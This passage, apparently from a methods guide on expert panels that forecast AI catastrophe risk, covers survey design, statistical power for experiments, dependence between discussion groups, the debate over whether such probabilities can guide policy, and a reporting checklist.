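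Asking the same people again later helps to separate changes of opinion from changes in who took part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as an advantage of LEAP over one-off surveys, which suffer from framing effects, selection bias and anchoring. When the median in the AI Impacts survey doubled, nobody could tell how much of the change came from having different respondents. With a fixed panel, the organiser can limit the comparison to people who answered both times.

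LEAP also includes questions that resolve soon enough to serve as test questions, with prizes for accuracy. In one of its first surveys, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%. AI has since solved one. Someone who answered 60% therefore has a Brier score of 0.16, while anyone below 30% scores worse than 0.49. One question is weak evidence of anybody's skill, but after dozens the institute can check whether the most and least accurate members give different estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

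Readers can run some checks themselves. In LEAP's first survey, experts gave slow AI progress by 2030 a 28% chance on average and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. They later put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For the overall figure to be 0.3%, the chance under moderate progress has to be

**(0.3 − 0.28 × 0.08 − 0.23 × 1)/0.49 ≈ 0.1%**

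which lies between the other two, as it should. This is only a rough check, because it mixes means with medians from surveys about a year apart. It also relies on the panel's three descriptions of progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objects to the framing of the question that made respondents choose between them. Anyone who expects a future unlike all three has to pick the nearest, which makes any forecast tied to that choice harder to interpret.

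### How many people an experiment needs

The most convincing check is an experiment in which the organiser randomly gives people different invitations or different reading packs. Most workshops are too small for one. With n people in each arm and a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To count as statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To pass that mark in 80% of experiments, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. So

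**d = 2.8 × √(2/n), or n ≈ 15.7/d²**

where d is the true difference in standard deviations.

| People in each arm | Smallest difference detected with 80% power | If estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points | If estimates typically differ by a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4 standard deviations | 14 points | 25-fold |
| 20 | 0.9 | 9 points | 8-fold |
| 50 | 0.56 | 5.6 points | 3.6-fold |
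| 175 | 0.3 | 3 points | 2-fold |

The last column is for questions on which people's answers range over several orders of magnitude. The analyst then compares logarithms, and a standard deviation of one means a factor of ten. Two arms of 20 would miss a new invitation title that tripled everyone's estimate more often than they detected it. (The formula is slightly optimistic for the smallest groups.)

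Large panels are therefore the right place to test such things. If the 339 experts in LEAP's first three surveys were split in half, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.3 standard deviations. For the 272 in the Delphi study, it would be 0.34 on a question that everyone answered, but 0.96 on environmental harm, which only 34 people rated. Researchers who find no significant effect should report the smallest effect they could have detected, or readers may take "not significant" to mean that the wording made no difference.

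Asking people for an estimate before the experiment reduces the number of participants needed, because the analyst can adjust for where each person started. If people's estimates before and after the reading have a correlation of 0.8, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. An experiment on reading packs that needed 175 people in each arm would then need 63, or 80 to allow for the Delphi study's drop-out rate. This method won't work for experiments on invitations, since nobody gives an estimate before being invited.

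### Why a discussion group counts as one result

These numbers assume that people answer independently, which stops being true once they talk. If one persuasive member convinces seven others, the organiser has eight similar answers that all came from the same discussion.

SaferAI's pilot shows how misleading it can be to treat group members' answers as independent. On the hardest puzzle, one group's three answers were all between 70% and 75%, and the other group's two were both 38%. If all five answers are counted as independent, the groups' averages are more than 15 standard errors apart. If the groups had received different reading packs, an analyst might have been certain that the packs caused the difference. But these two groups had the same pack and still settled on different arguments, and a study with only one group per pack can't show how often that happens.

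Under the earlier formula for dependent sources, a group of eight whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 counts as only 1.8 independent people. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations after discussion would then take about 790 people (99 groups) in each arm instead of 175 people. Even a difference of 0.9 standard deviations would take 12 groups in each arm.

An experiment on discussion also needs at least eight groups, or 64 people in groups of eight. With three groups in each arm, there are only 20 ways to divide the six groups, and in 2 of them the three highest groups end up in the same arm. If the pack has no effect, even the most lopsided result possible therefore occurs by chance one time in ten. With four groups in each arm, there are 70 ways, and the most lopsided result occurs by chance about 3% of the time. The private estimates that people give before the discussion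 still count individually, which is another reason to collect them.

Members of a Delphi panel never meet, but they influence one another through the feedback. In the MIT and Queensland study, everyone who rated a risk saw the same charts and comments, headed by a summary that an AI model had written. In the published example, on AI that pursues its own goals, the summary begins with the concerned experts' views and puts the doubters' views near the end. The opposite order might have changed the whole panel's ratings. The published 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects variation between experts but not any effect of how the summary was written, because there was only one panel and one summary.

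### The argument that these numbers should not guide policy

Even a flawless panel would not satisfy the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept. For example, if it restricts the release of open AI models because of a forecast, it has to explain the forecast to the companies and users who lose out.

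Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20%. Human extinction by AI has only loose comparisons, such as the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution, and we can't use them to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory of AI and society. That leaves the third, personal judgement, and they think stating a guess as a number makes it look more rigorous than it is.

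Narayanan objects to estimates of existential risk, not to forecasting in general. He advises LEAP, co-wrote its paper and calls the project extremely valuable.

One reply is that comparable cases do exist. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected comparisons for superhuman AI, including the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Depending on how one combines them, they give a starting estimate of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 for human extinction by 2070. This range supports both sides, because it gives people a reason not to treat the risk as zero, but its highest figure is over 1,600 times its lowest, compared with the insurer's 20%.

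A better reply is that a decision may not need a precise probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a safeguard would cut its probability by a tenth. The safeguard is worth $1 trillion multiplied by the probability. If it costs $1 billion, it pays for itself at any probability above 0.1%, so someone who believes 0.3% and someone who believes 12% should both support it. If it costs $50 billion, it pays for itself only above 5%, so only the second person should support it. Unreliable estimates can therefore justify cheap precautions but not expensive ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor are most concerned about expensive ones. They could also object that the one-tenth reduction is a guess.

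Governments also can't avoid judging the risk. A government that does nothing is acting as if the probability were low, and it owes an explanation to the people who would be harmed if that judgement were wrong. A panel can help with this explanation because its members write down their reasons. For instance, LEAP's experts disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. A minister can present that argument to the public, and critics can challenge it, without relying on the figure of 0.3%.

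The objection is strongest when someone compares a panel's number with an engineering limit. The Delphi researchers write that many frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, and one of them compared AI with nuclear power and aviation in the GlobeNewswire release. But their paper describes the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. Engineers can base part of their estimates for a reactor on records of how often pumps and valves fail, while the Delphi experts had no comparable records for most of the 24 risks.

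A government can rely more on the parts of a forecast that can be checked against recorded outcomes. Each year it can compare estimates of cybercrime losses with the FBI's figures and give more weight to people whose estimates were close. These checks won't validate anyone's probability of extinction, but the smaller harms alone would justify many of the policies a government might adopt.

### A one-page reporting checklist

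In 2024, Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues published ACCORD, a 35-item medical guideline for reporting consensus studies. It only covers how fully a study is described, so a badly run workshop could still comply with it. The checklist below condenses the ACCORD items that matter most for an AI workshop and adds items for forecasts.

Details that seem minor can be hard to recover later. For example, the Delphi paper gives two different thresholds for agreement about who is responsible for a risk. Among other conditions, the main text requires more than 60% of experts to have chosen the median rating, but the supplement gives 50%. Organisers can avoid such slips by completing the rows on the question, the panel and the analysis before sending the first invitation, and publishing that version with its date.

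| Item | What to report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Exact wording, the definition of each outcome, the deadline and any assumption about policy | ACCORD, extended |
| Panel | Who was eligible, who chose the members, and why that number | ACCORD |
| Invitation | The full text, every recruitment route and any payment | ACCORD, extended |
| Replies | Numbers invited, refusing, silent and accepting, by field and earlier view | Added |
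| Reading | The pack itself, its authors, the date of the last search, and the rule on AI assistants | ACCORD, extended |
| Training | Length, content and every example that contained a number | Added |
| Rounds | What participants saw between rounds, who or what summarised it, and who could identify whom | ACCORD, extended |
| Drop-out | Numbers answering each question in each round, and the first estimates of those who left | ACCORD, extended |
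| Agreement | The threshold for consensus, if there was one, and when the organiser set it | ACCORD |
| Estimates | Results before reading, after reading and after discussion | Added |
| Averages | Mean, median and range, overall and by field and earlier view | Added |
| Test questions | The questions, the scores and the result with and without weights | Added |
| Experiments | What the organiser randomised, the number of people or groups in each arm, and the smallest effect they could detect | Added |
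| Changes | Every departure from the plan, with the reason | ACCORD |
| Interests | Who paid, what they could influence, and the organisers' and panellists' stakes in the result | ACCORD |
| Data | Anonymous individual answers and reasons, as far as the consent form allows | Added |
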